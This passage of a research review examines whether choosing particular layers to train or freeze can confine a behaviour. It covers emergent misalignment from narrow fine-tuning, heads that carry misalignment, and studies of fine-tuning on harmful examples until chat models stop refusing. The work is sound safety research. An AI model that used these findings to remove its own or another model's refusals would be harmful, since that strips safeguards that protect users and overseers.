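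The ranking also depends on how one measures the gradient. The first normalisation layer has 128 weights, while block 3 has about 2 million. If Pasichnyk's figures are norms over whole groups of weights, dividing each by the square root of the number of weights in its group, as GRASS does, would move the first normalisation layer from sixth place to first.

There are several reasons not to generalise much from this experiment:

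- It used one small image model and one dataset, and the difference between the best and worst sets was only 38 errors, or 0.38 percentage points of accuracy.
- Pasichnyk trained most sets only once. Repeating the gradient-based choice gave 7 and 8, but a set that had fixed 22 errors in an earlier experiment fixed 9 in this one. A change of that size could move a set many places in the ranking.
- The gradients came from misclassified test images, whereas the retraining apparently used the ordinary training images. In a training log from an earlier run of the same procedure, the loss was already 0.0018 after the first epoch, so there was very little left to learn. GRASS and Aletheia measure gradients on the data they train on, which gives the gradients a better chance of being informative.

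### Can small gradients rule layers out?

Gradient norms may help to avoid poor layers without identifying the best ones, which would reconcile these results. The more successful methods don't rely on an exact ranking of the layers. Auto-RGN changes learning rates, and GRASS gives every layer some chance of training. Aletheia selects half the layers, so it mostly has to avoid the worst ones. GRASS lost its average advantage over random choice when it kept its first measurements for the whole run, and Auto-SNR failed badly on one dataset when it froze layers outright.

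Even using gradient norms only to choose which layers to freeze can fail. It would have failed for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, where Xu and colleagues found that the best layers to train had the smallest raw gradient norms. Reducing a low-gradient layer's learning rate, or training it less often, is therefore safer than freezing it for the whole run.

There is also little evidence on whether gradient-based selection can change one behaviour without changing others, because nearly all these trials measure average accuracy on a task. Lee and colleagues report accuracy only on the new data, so a classifier that had lost the ability to recognise clean photographs could still score well. *Aletheia* tests general knowledge, mathematics and coding, but not whether a model still refuses the same requests. Pasichnyk's error counts come closest to measuring side effects. In one run, retraining the three groups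 with the largest gradients corrected 62 errors and introduced 55 new ones.

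## Can a chosen behaviour be trained into a few layers?

Emergent misalignment allows a more direct test of specificity than average task accuracy does. It occurs when a chat model trained on harmful answers from one narrow field also starts to give harmful answers in unrelated fields. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) traces the finding to a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code. If the aim is to change answers in one field only, the rate of harmful answers in that field measures efficacy, and the rate in other fields measures how badly specificity fails.

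### One adapter in layer 24 of 48

Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 how small the trained part can be. They froze a chat model and added a LoRA of rank 1 to the output matrix of an MLP. At rank 1, LoRA's matrix B is a single column b and its matrix A is a single row a. If u is the vector of the MLP's hidden activations, the MLP then adds this to the running state:

W₀u + s · (a · u) · b

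The scaling factor s is fixed (at 256 in Rao and colleagues' version), so training adjusts only one direction, b, and one pattern, a, which sets how much of b the layer adds at each token. A steering vector is simpler because it adds the same amount of b at every token.

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a LessWrong post by the same group, reports results for a 48-layer model with adapters only in layer 24. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to new medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Training one layer was enough to produce the behaviour but did not confine it to medicine.

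According to a co-author's comment under the post, single-layer adapters worked best in the central layers, and steering vectors caused the most misalignment in layers 20 to 28. An adapter in layer 29, 30 or 31 could produce bad medical advice without general misalignment, but it produced little such advice. Single-layer rank-1 adapters no longer worked above layer 31.

Of the results here, only the one for layers 29 to 31 suggests that the choice of layer can narrow the effect. This evidence is weak, because an adapter that has little effect on medical answers may also change other answers too little for a judge to notice. A fairer comparison would scale down an adapter in layer 24 until the model gave bad medical advice as rarely as it does with the adapter in layers 29 to 31, and then compare the rates of bad answers to general questions.

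The comment also describes a model with adapters in all 48 layers. Removing the adapters from the first 12 and last 12 layers after training reduced misalignment by only about 25%. This fits the finding that central layers are most effective. However, the outer adapters may not account for exactly a quarter of the effect, because all the adapters were trained together and adjusted to one another.

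### What kept the bad advice within medicine

The group first tried to narrow the behaviour by mixing in good advice from other fields. The model still became generally misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. General misalignment reached zero only when they diluted the bad advice 1 to 12, and at that dilution the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

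A penalty on changes outside medicine worked much better:

loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ · KL(original model, fine-tuned model)

The KL divergence measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. To get examples to compute it on, the group asked GPT-4o to turn each medical example into a parallel one from another field, such as finance, with a correct and an incorrect answer. The penalty keeps the fine-tuned model's probabilities on these examples close to the original model's. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight, and a value of 1,000,000 gave the best narrow steering vector.

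| Training data and loss | Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| Diluted 1 to 12 with good advice from other fields | Less than 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

The adapters were in layer 24 both with and without the penalty, so the choice of layer can't explain the difference. The penalty produced a narrow effect whether the group trained a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter or a rank-32 adapter, and the group reports similar results with adapters in every layer.

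A rate of 0% doesn't guarantee that the broad behaviour is absent. With a smaller λ, some models gave misaligned answers to general questions only after the group multiplied the trained weights by a larger factor. Training had moved these models towards the broad behaviour, but not far enough to show in their original answers. With a larger λ, scaling up the weights did not produce general misalignment.

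The narrow behaviour also did not last without the penalty. When the group removed it and continued training on the same medical data, both the steering vectors and the LoRA adapters became generally misaligned again. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow. The group trained the same layer throughout, so these changes in behaviour came from changing the loss.

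Repeated training on a few examples also produced a narrow effect without a penalty. About four examples could be enough for a rank-1 adapter, and 15 to 25 were enough for a rank-32 adapter. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all their misaligned answers were in Mandarin.

### Why training favours the broad behaviour

The group scaled the trained weights of each adapter's broad and narrow versions up and down and measured the loss on the medical data. The broad version reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller weight norm. Its output also differed more from the original model's, with about twice the KL divergence on both medical and general questions. So even within one layer, a smaller weight update can have a larger effect.

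The broad version was also more robust to noise. For trained weights x, the group used

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

where y is random and perpendicular to x. If x and y have the same norm, x′ has that norm too, so only the direction changes. At ε = 0.6, for example, 80% of the original x remains. For any given ε, the loss rose more for the narrow version.

One author suggests that the broad model's loss is lower because it gives bad advice everywhere, so it doesn't have to distinguish medical questions from others. A narrow model does, and its mistakes add a lot to its loss. Suppose a narrow model gives the training answer's next token a probability of 0.8 in nine cases out of ten, but misclassifies the tenth question as non-medical and gives the token a probability of 0.01. Its average probability is 0.72 and its average loss is 0.66. A broad model that always gives 0.65 has a lower average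 probability, but its loss is only 0.43.

A reader objected that language models recognise medical questions very reliably. Another replied that a little doubt is enough, such as whether jaw pain is a medical or a dental problem. Neither the author nor the second reader claims to have shown that this doubt is the cause. A simpler reason for the narrow version's higher loss is that the penalty gave training a second aim. The return to broad misalignment is better evidence that the medical data favour broad misalignment, because training without the penalty could have improved the narrow version instead.

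### Did the gradient norm mark the change?

Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition during training, with a spike in the gradient norm. Rao and colleagues looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using 6,000 financial questions, each with a safe and a risky answer. They trained the model in alternating phases on risky and safe answers, using either one rank-1 adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the model. They then sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. A judge model scored each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

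They reproduced the misalignment but found no clear spike in the gradient norm, apart from one near step 200 that they consider spurious. They also checked whether the rank-1 adapter's vectors changed direction abruptly, by comparing each vector with its values five steps earlier and five steps later. They found such a turn near step 200 of the first phase, but not in the later phases. Neither a gradient spike nor an abrupt turn consistently accompanied misaligned behaviour.

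Gradient norms were lower during the phase with safe answers, and Rao and colleagues interpret this as possible resistance to misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and length could also explain the lower norms, as it could for Li and colleagues' gradients. Another possible reason is that safe answers are probably easier for a chat model to predict.

The difference in length also affected the test of persistence. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and further risky training didn't bring it back. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of this rapid recovery disappeared, and risky training could misalign the model again. We therefore can't infer from the adapter's position how well the behaviour survives further training, because that depends heavily on the form of the new data.

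### Five attention heads that carry the effect

A change to one layer's output has to pass through the later layers before it affects an answer. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for attention heads that carry misalignment in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They had trained these versions on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, using rank-32 adapters in both the attention and MLP parts.

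For each version, they subtracted the average activations on aligned answers from the average on misaligned answers, which gave a direction associated with misalignment in the running state at layer 23 of 36. They then ran the original model, patched in the fine-tuned output of one head at a time, and measured how far each head moved the state towards that direction. They ranked 368 heads by this measure and selected the top five for each version. Three heads, in layers 18 and 21, were in the top five for all three versions.

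The main test reverses the patch, replacing the outputs of a fine-tuned model's five selected heads with the original model's outputs while the fine-tuned model writes its answer. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to nine prompts, with 16 answers per prompt.

| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Five selected heads restored | Five random heads in the same layers restored |
|---|---|---|---|
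| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The third column of percentages is an average over ten random selections of heads, each matched layer by layer to the chosen heads. The effect therefore depends on the particular heads, not just on their layers. This conclusion is less certain for the medical version, where the chosen heads' advantage over random heads was 10.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 20.2). The number of coherent answers did not fall in any of the three versions.

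Restoring a head's output removes both the changes to the head's own weights and its response to changes in earlier layers, so the experiment can't show whether training put the behaviour into these heads or whether they pass on a change that began elsewhere. It does show that bad advice from three different fields acts partly through the same heads. Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between versions of the model. On fixed pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, the swapped outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference.

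### Sending different examples to different weights

Layer-restricted training lets every example update the same chosen weights. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) propose in *Gradient Routing*, instead decides for each example, or even each token, which weights it may update. It does this by multiplying gradients by a mask during the backward pass:

routed gradient at v = Σ α(v, u) · (routed gradient at u) · ∂u/∂v

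Here v is any intermediate value in the network, and the sum runs over the values u computed directly from it. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. Setting an α to 0 blocks the signal along that connection for that example. In practice, Cloud and colleagues mask the outputs of whole layers or of chosen units. For an output y and a mask m, the program computes

m · y + (1 − m) · stop(y)

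where stop(y) has the same value as y but passes no gradient back. The two terms always add up to y, so the forward pass doesn't change, while the gradient is multiplied by m.

To remove knowledge from a model, they combine this with three steps, which they call Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Add new units to some of the layers.
2. Train on all the data, but on chosen tokens from the unwanted topic, reduce the learning rate for the original units in those layers.
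3. Delete the new units, then fine-tune briefly on acceptable data to repair the damage.

Their largest language-model experiment used a transformer with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted these units, fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on general web text and then retrained it on two examples of the unwanted text. The table shows how much higher the loss was than before the deletion.

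| Test text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Hazardous biology, without the 20 routed tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Deletion alone damaged general text more than biology, so it wasn't specific to biology. Biology was the more damaged of the two only after the repair, when its loss remained 0.18 higher, a rise of about 20% in perplexity, compared with about 3% for general text. Retraining on two examples is also a weak test of whether someone could restore the knowledge.

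In the second row, the model also became worse at predicting biology tokens that Cloud and colleagues hadn't routed. They call this absorption. Routing a few tokens creates useful features in the chosen units, and those units then help to predict related text, which makes the rest of the network less likely to learn the same features. Similarly, when they routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the running state, that coordinate also became associated with other US states and with Californian cities.

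Cloud and colleagues' only test of the idea on behaviour was a small simulation in which a program moves around a 5 × 5 grid towards a diamond or a ghost. They routed the learning for each destination to its own module, then used the diamond module alone. With labels for 5% of the squares, this worked about as well as other methods with six times as many labels. They warn that the method works only if the remaining module behaves sensibly on its own, which can't be taken for granted in a language model.

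The method is also sensitive to the choice of data, units and mask weights, and Cloud and colleagues often had to accept worse performance on the data they wanted to keep.

### A later test, with gradient norms

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces SGTM, a variant that changes two parts of the method. SGTM masks the gradients of the weights instead of those of the activations, which leaves the rest of the backward pass intact. It also switches off the reserved weights during the forward pass on text known to be acceptable, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.

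They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology, then deleted these after training. To test whether the removal lasted, they fine-tuned all the remaining weights on data that was half biology, until the loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model.

| How the biology was removed | Fine-tuning steps to relearn it |
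|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 50 |
| Leaving biology articles out of the training data | 325 |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
| SGTM | 350 |

With SGTM, the removal was about as durable as if the models had never been trained on the articles. Loss on other topics rose slightly, by an amount equivalent to about 5% less training. The models are very small by current standards, and the tests measure loss on text, so they don't show whether SGTM could remove a behaviour such as giving harmful advice.

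Some biology text always goes unlabelled, so Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled text leaks into the other weights. They used a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted content. In one test, a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) had no label. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was below 1%.

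In a version with perfect labels, Shilov and colleagues also compared the relative gradient norms of the two groups of weights, with all masks switched off. Spanish text mostly gave larger values for the reserved weights, and English text for the others. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, even though the leakage tests suggested that these weights learned little Spanish. They conclude that a gradient's size doesn't fully describe what an update teaches, and that its direction probably matters too.

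### Choosing heads before training them

LoFiT starts from a trained model and selects attention heads for a particular task. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*, first freeze the model and learn a vector of scaling factors A for the output z of every head:

z → (1 + A) · z

The multiplication is element by element, and a penalty keeps most factors small. The heads whose A has the largest norm, 3% of them in the main experiments, go on to the second step. There the scaling factors disappear, and training learns a vector v for each selected head, which it adds to the head's output at every token:

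z → z + v

Yin and colleagues compared this selection with others of the same size, using at most 500 training examples per task. The figures below are percentages averaged over Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, MQuAKE tests reasoning from altered facts, and CLUTRR tests reasoning about family relationships.

| Heads that receive a trained vector | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Average |
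|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads from the layers that best separate right from wrong answers | 43.6 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 67.2 |
| Random heads | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 | 69.4 |
| Heads with the largest v after training all heads | 49.7 | 71.4 | 88.6 | 69.9 |
| Heads that best separate right from wrong answers | 56.8 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| LoFiT | 58.4 | 73.0 | 88.7 | 73.4 |

Putting the vectors in whole layers did worst on average, which suggests that a layer is too coarse a unit for this purpose. Choosing the heads that changed most when all heads were trained was hardly better than choosing at random. LoFiT also scores heads by the size of a learned change, but the change is to scaling factors, which can only strengthen or weaken what a head already produces. Yin and colleagues suggest that this restriction reduces overfitting during selection.

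The benefit of selecting which heads to train depends on the task. LoFiT beats random heads by 6.4 points on TruthfulQA but by only 0.5 on CLUTRR. The best heads for one task also don't always suit another. On TruthfulQA, training heads selected for the other two tasks gave accuracy 5 to 12 points lower than training heads selected for TruthfulQA, which is about the level of random heads or below.

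These results concern where a task is easiest to learn, not whether the training affects only that task. The vector v is the same for every input, so a head selected for truthfulness also receives it during an arithmetic problem. Testing specificity would require training on one task and measuring how much behaviour changes on the others.

### Why one layer doesn't confine a behaviour

The rank-1 adapter shows most clearly why a local change to the weights can have a broad effect. All the new learning is in one place, and deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly. Yet on any prompt, its effect depends on how much of b it adds to the running state and on how strongly the later layers respond to b. For a small change in the state at one token, the effect on some measure of behaviour is approximately

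s · (a · u) · (b · k)

where k is the gradient of that measure with respect to the state just after the layer. A medical question and a financial question have different values of u and k, but they share a, b and all the frozen layers that follow.

Suppose s · (a · u) is 1 for a medical question and 0.8 for a financial one, and b · k is 2 for both. The adapter then moves the behaviour by 2 in medicine and by 1.6 in finance. To confine the change to medicine, training would have to find a pattern a that gives zero for financial questions, or a direction b that affects only the answers to medical questions. Training on bad medical advice alone doesn't encourage either solution, because the loss never includes a financial question, but adding the KL penalty does.

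Meeting that extra condition can also require larger weights. If the new pattern lowers the value for medical questions from 1 to 0.5, b has to double to have the same effect on them. This could explain why the narrow adapters have larger norms, though the group's measurements don't establish that it does.

The choice of layer still matters because it determines which distinctions are available in u and how many layers come after the change. That may be why adapters in layers 29 to 31 could be narrow. But the frozen layers process the altered state on every prompt where the adapter adds to it.

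## Does locating a behaviour show which layers to train or freeze?

Activation patching and similar tests can show that certain layers compute a behaviour, but researchers have found mixed evidence that those are also the layers to change or protect. They have tested whether an edit to a fact works best in the layers that store it, whether fine-tuning works best in the layers a task depends on, and whether freezing the layers that produce refusals keeps a model refusing.

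### Causal tracing and edits to facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that looks for the layers that hold a fact. It compares three runs of a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. In the ordinary run, the model gives "Seattle" a high probability.
2. In the second run, random noise in the token vectors for "The Space Needle" hides the subject, and the probability collapses.
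3. The third run has the same noise, but the researcher puts back the ordinary run's activations at one token and layer, and the later layers continue from there.

The more of the lost probability returns, the more those activations reveal about the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, express this as a fraction:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_ordinary − p_noised)

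For the Space Needle, the ordinary probability is 0.923 and the noised probability is 0.001. If restoring some activations raised it to 0.5, the tracing effect would be 0.54. Hase and colleagues restore the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and use the largest effect over all tokens as each layer's result.

They then tested whether this number predicts where an edit will succeed, using GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 facts that it already completed correctly. The editing method, ROME, replaces a fact with a false one by making a rank-1 change to one MLP matrix. They tried editing at nine layers and scored each edit by how far it moved the probability of the new answer towards 1.

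A fact with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to overwrite there. In fact the correlation at layer 6 was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also computed how much of the variation in edit success (R²) they could predict from the layer and from the tracing effect:

| Used to predict edit success | R² |
|---|---|
| Which layer the edit changes | 0.947 |
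| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the layer was known, tracing explained only 0.1 percentage points more. But ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 0.947 probably reflects the poor results at the last layer.

Further experiments show that this ceiling isn't the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues added three other editing methods, including fine-tuning a single layer, and four other aims, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all combinations, the choice of layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left room for tracing to help, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when they fine-tuned the model to give the true answer despite noise in the subject, which closely copies the conditions of causal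 tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing result to choose one.

Tracing was no better at predicting whether an edit held up on rewordings of the prompt, or left neighbouring facts unchanged, than at predicting whether it worked on the original prompt.

Hase and colleagues hypothesise that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, since information about a fact builds up gradually over many layers. But they point out that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it should matter where information enters the running state.

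These results don't invalidate causal tracing, which helped to show that facts depend on MLP activations at the last token of the subject. ROME edits also work better on average when they target that token. The experiments cover only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so they don't show what happens with a broader behaviour such as refusal.

### Training the layers a model relies on most

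Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, use localisation to decide where to put LoRA matrices. They describe their analysis as path patching, which follows an effect along particular connections in a network, but they select layers with a simpler test. Before any training, they set a layer's attention output to zero, then separately its MLP output, and measure how much each change affects the probability p of the model's preferred next token:

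layer score = mean of ( |p − p without attention| + |p − p without MLP| )

If p is 0.6, and falls to 0.5 without the layer's attention and to 0.2 without its MLP, the score for that input is the sum of the two drops, 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The default of thirty inputs is enough, and scoring every layer takes about a minute or less.

The table compares LoRA in every layer with LoRA in the higher-scoring half. The figures are accuracies in percent.

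| Model | All layers | Higher-scoring half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 51.8 | 52.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 55.8 | 56.2 | +0.4 |
| Qwen-3B | 57.2 | 59.1 | +1.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 79.8 | 80.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 84.5 | 85.8 | +1.3 |
| LLaMA-3B | 56.0 | 57.5 | +1.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | 69.0 | 69.8 | +0.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 71.8 | 72.5 | +0.7 |

The average gain is 0.9 points. Zuo and colleagues do not report how much these scores vary between runs, but if neither method were better, the smaller selection would score higher in all eight comparisons only once in 256 times.

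Results with about 30% of the layers are less consistent. The four models of up to 3 billion parameters gained 1.2 to 2.2 points, but Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B gained only about 0.2 points on average over three runs. The 1.9-point average gain for Qwen2.5-3B over eight tests also looks doubtful. Nearly all of it came from PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, where the baseline of LoRA in all layers scored 60.6%. That baseline scored 76.0% with a lower LoRA rank and 74.2% with a higher one, so the run at this rank may have gone badly.

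To compare the scores with other ways of choosing layers, Zuo and colleagues also trained random layers, the first layers and the last layers of a 36-layer model. They measured perplexity on Chinese instructions, where lower is better:

| Layers trained | Highest scores | Random | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.05 | 24.62 | 21.06 | 24.86 |
| 12 | 12.32 | 16.42 | 14.06 | 15.00 |
| 20 | 9.04 | 9.84 | 9.77 | 10.33 |
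| 28 | 6.97 | 7.30 | 6.55 | 8.04 |
| 36 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

Using the scores to choose layers clearly helps when training only a few, but when training 28, choosing the first 28 works better. Accuracy is higher when some layers are left out, but perplexity is lowest when every layer is trained, so whether leaving layers out helps depends on the measure.

In a second comparison, Zuo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on English instructions. It reached 75.2% when they chose the layers using those instructions and 73.5% when they chose them using programming examples. A version with random layers reached 70.2%, but they don't specify whether it was also trained on the English instructions. If it was, about two thirds of the advantage over random choice came from layers that suited either kind of data.

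Zuo and colleagues don't compare their method with gradient-based selection, which has a mixed record against random choice. They report only that, when LoRA was applied to every layer, gradients were two to five times smaller in the layers their method would leave out. A gradient ranking might therefore have chosen many of the same layers. The experiments support choosing layers by the scores rather than at random, but they don't show that the scores work better than gradients.

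This result is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that an edit's success depended heavily on which layer was edited, but not on where the particular fact was located. Zuo and colleagues' scores may mainly give a general ranking of a model's layers, which would explain why layers selected using programming examples were still useful for other instructions.

### How Li and colleagues found the safety layers

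Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the layers where a chat model begins to process malicious questions differently from normal ones. They studied the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini. Every prompt ended with the same words after the question, so the last token's vector started out identical across prompts, and any later difference came from what the layers added.

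They compared these vectors, layer by layer, for 500 random pairs of questions. In the first few layers, a normal and a malicious question were no further apart in angle than two normal questions. In the middle layers a gap opened, then levelled off. The pre-trained versions of three of the models had no noticeable gap, so Li and colleagues attribute it to safety training. (Phi-3's developers had not released a pre-trained version.)

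To find the boundaries more precisely, they multiplied the weights in a run of neighbouring layers by a constant close to 1 and counted how many of 721 harmless questions the model refused. These questions contained dangerous-sounding verbs, as in asking how to kill a computer process. Malicious questions were less useful for this purpose because the models already refused nearly all of them. Some of the counts for Llama-2-7B, with a constant of 1.15, show how the search proceeds:

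| Layers scaled | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|
| None | 169 |
| 9 to 12 | 187 |
| 9 to 14 | 237 |
| 9 to 16 | 219 |
| 6 to 14 | 297 |
| 4 to 14 | 202 |

The search sets the upper end at layer 14, then the lower end at layer 6. Li and colleagues call layers 6 to 14 the model's safety layers. The test shows that strengthening these layers makes the model refuse more, but it doesn't show that training would have to change them to make the model refuse less.

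### Freezing the safety layers on ordinary data

To test whether refusal persists, Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on several thousand ordinary, harmless conversations, with and without the safety layers frozen. They then counted how many of 520 malicious questions it was willing to answer:

| Model | Before training | All layers trained | Safety layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 44.4% | 9.6% |
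| Llama-2-7B | 1.4% | 10.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2B | 3.3% | 18.3% | 5.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.8% | 40.0% | 7.1% |

On average, full fine-tuning raised the rate by 25.5 points, and freezing the safety layers limited the rise to 3.5 points. Scores on the new task and on MMLU changed little. With the same share of scattered neurons that earlier research had linked to safety frozen instead, the models lost about as much refusal as under full fine-tuning. The paper also reports that freezing other runs of neighbouring layers gave no protection.

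This is good evidence that localisation can guide freezing. Refusal largely persisted through further training, and the choice of layers mattered.

The protection weakened once the data included harmful examples. Li and colleagues added 50, 100 or 200 harmful examples to 1,000 harmless ones. With 50, Llama-2-7B answered 7.9% of the malicious questions when the safety layers were frozen and 26.0% when they were not. Those rates rose to 25.6% and 53.7% with 100 harmful examples, and to 68.3% and 93.5% with 200.

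### Freezing layers against harmful examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ask whether Hase and colleagues' finding also applies to defence, that is, to protecting a behaviour in the place where it was found. They fine-tuned six chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests with harmful answers until the models stopped refusing. To locate the damage, they replaced the fine-tuned model's running state after one layer with the original model's, for the prompt and every token of the answer.

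Refusal returned abruptly at a certain depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the state after layer 12 brought refusal back on at most 5% of requests, compared with 77% to 91% after layer 15. Lee and colleagues then repeated the training from the original model, with every layer frozen up to about the depth where refusal had returned.

With 100 harmful examples, freezing did not preserve refusal in any of the six models, which refused 0% to 4% of harmful requests, compared with more than 90% before training. Patching now restored refusal only at layers above the frozen ones. This is unavoidable, because the frozen lower layers are identical in both models, so restoring their output changes nothing. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the depth at which patching restored refusal moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, well above the frozen layers. That depth stayed at layer 15 when Lee and colleagues froze only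 the lowest layers, well below it.

In the same four models, they also froze the safety layers that Li and colleagues had reported. After training on harmful examples, the models refused 0% to 19% of harmful requests, down from more than 92%. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere gave about the same result.

Lee and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Li and colleagues' original ones to the training data. They say the earlier tests used only ordinary or backdoor data, but Li and colleagues also tested mixtures containing harmful examples and found that the protection weakened. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

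Freezing did help when there were few harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused, as a range over three runs. Before training, it refused 92% to 96% of them.

| Training examples | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Same number frozen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| 5 harmful, 95 harmless | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
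| 15 harmful, 85 harmless | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 100 harmful | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |

With five harmful examples in the mixed data, Llama's refusals depended heavily on which layers were frozen, so the localisation had identified layers that matter for refusal. Llama also still learned the harmless task in the data. With 25 harmful examples, freezing no longer worked for Llama, but it preserved nearly all refusals in OLMo-2-7B and some in Tulu-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

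The refusal rate also understates how much safe behaviour the freeze preserved. Lee and colleagues count an answer as a refusal only if one of a fixed set of phrases appears near its start. They also scored the same answers with a safety classifier, Llama-Guard. For all six models trained on 100 harmful examples, it rated fewer answers unsafe when the located layers were frozen during training than when nothing was frozen. Freezing reduced the share rated unsafe from 89–95% to 23–63% for OLMo-2-13B, but only from 94–98% to 89–92% for Llama-3.1-8B.

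This is partly because 30% of the answers under the freeze contained no standard refusal but still counted as safe, compared with 7% without the freeze. Two thirds of these answers contained a legal or ethical warning. Some caution therefore remained, but in five of the six models about half or more of the answers were still unsafe.

### Restoring a behaviour and removing it

Training can sometimes remove a behaviour by changing a different layer from the one where patching restores it. Suppose a model refuses whenever one number in its running state ends above 1. For a harmful request, layer A adds 3 to this number and the later layer B adds nothing.

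| Model | Layer A adds | Layer B adds | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0 | 3 (refuses) |
| After training both layers | 0 | 0 | 0 (complies) |
| After training with A frozen | 3 | −3 | 0 (complies) |

In the second model, restoring the original state after layer A brings back the refusal, so patching correctly locates the damage in A. In the third, layer A works as before but layer B cancels its contribution, so restoring the state after A changes nothing. The same applies to facts, where an edit in B can override what A contributes.

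Patching results describe one trained model, but whether freezing layers will work depends on every model that training could reach by changing the remaining weights. If patching the state at layer 15 sharply restores refusal, that also doesn't mean layer 15 alone produced it, because the state there includes what every earlier layer added.

The example also suggests why freezing works on ordinary data. Training on such data doesn't reward the model for answering harmful requests, so refusal weakens only as a side effect of other changes. If those side effects do most of their damage in A, freezing A prevents most of it, and nothing pushes B to cancel A's output. Training on harmful examples does reward compliance, so the gradient pushes whichever layers are still trainable towards it.

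With only a few harmful examples, training may end before it removes the refusal. If each training step could lower A's contribution by 1 but B's by only 0.5, ending the refusal would take two steps if only A were trained and four if only B were. Three steps would then remove the refusal only if A could change. This would fit the results for Llama-3.1-8B, though neither study measured how quickly different layers can remove refusal.

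Recognising a harmful request is also different from refusing it. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts by the original models' activations, then applied it to the fine-tuned models, which had stopped refusing. It still ranked most harmful prompts above harmless ones, with scores of 0.75 to 0.995, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the information the models needed to refuse was therefore still in their activations.

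New classifiers did almost as well on three models without safety training, scoring 0.91 to 0.94. Li and colleagues had found no gap in angles in pre-trained models and concluded that these models don't distinguish the two kinds of question. Their measure probably missed the difference, because a difference confined to a small part of the vectors can have little effect on the angle between them.

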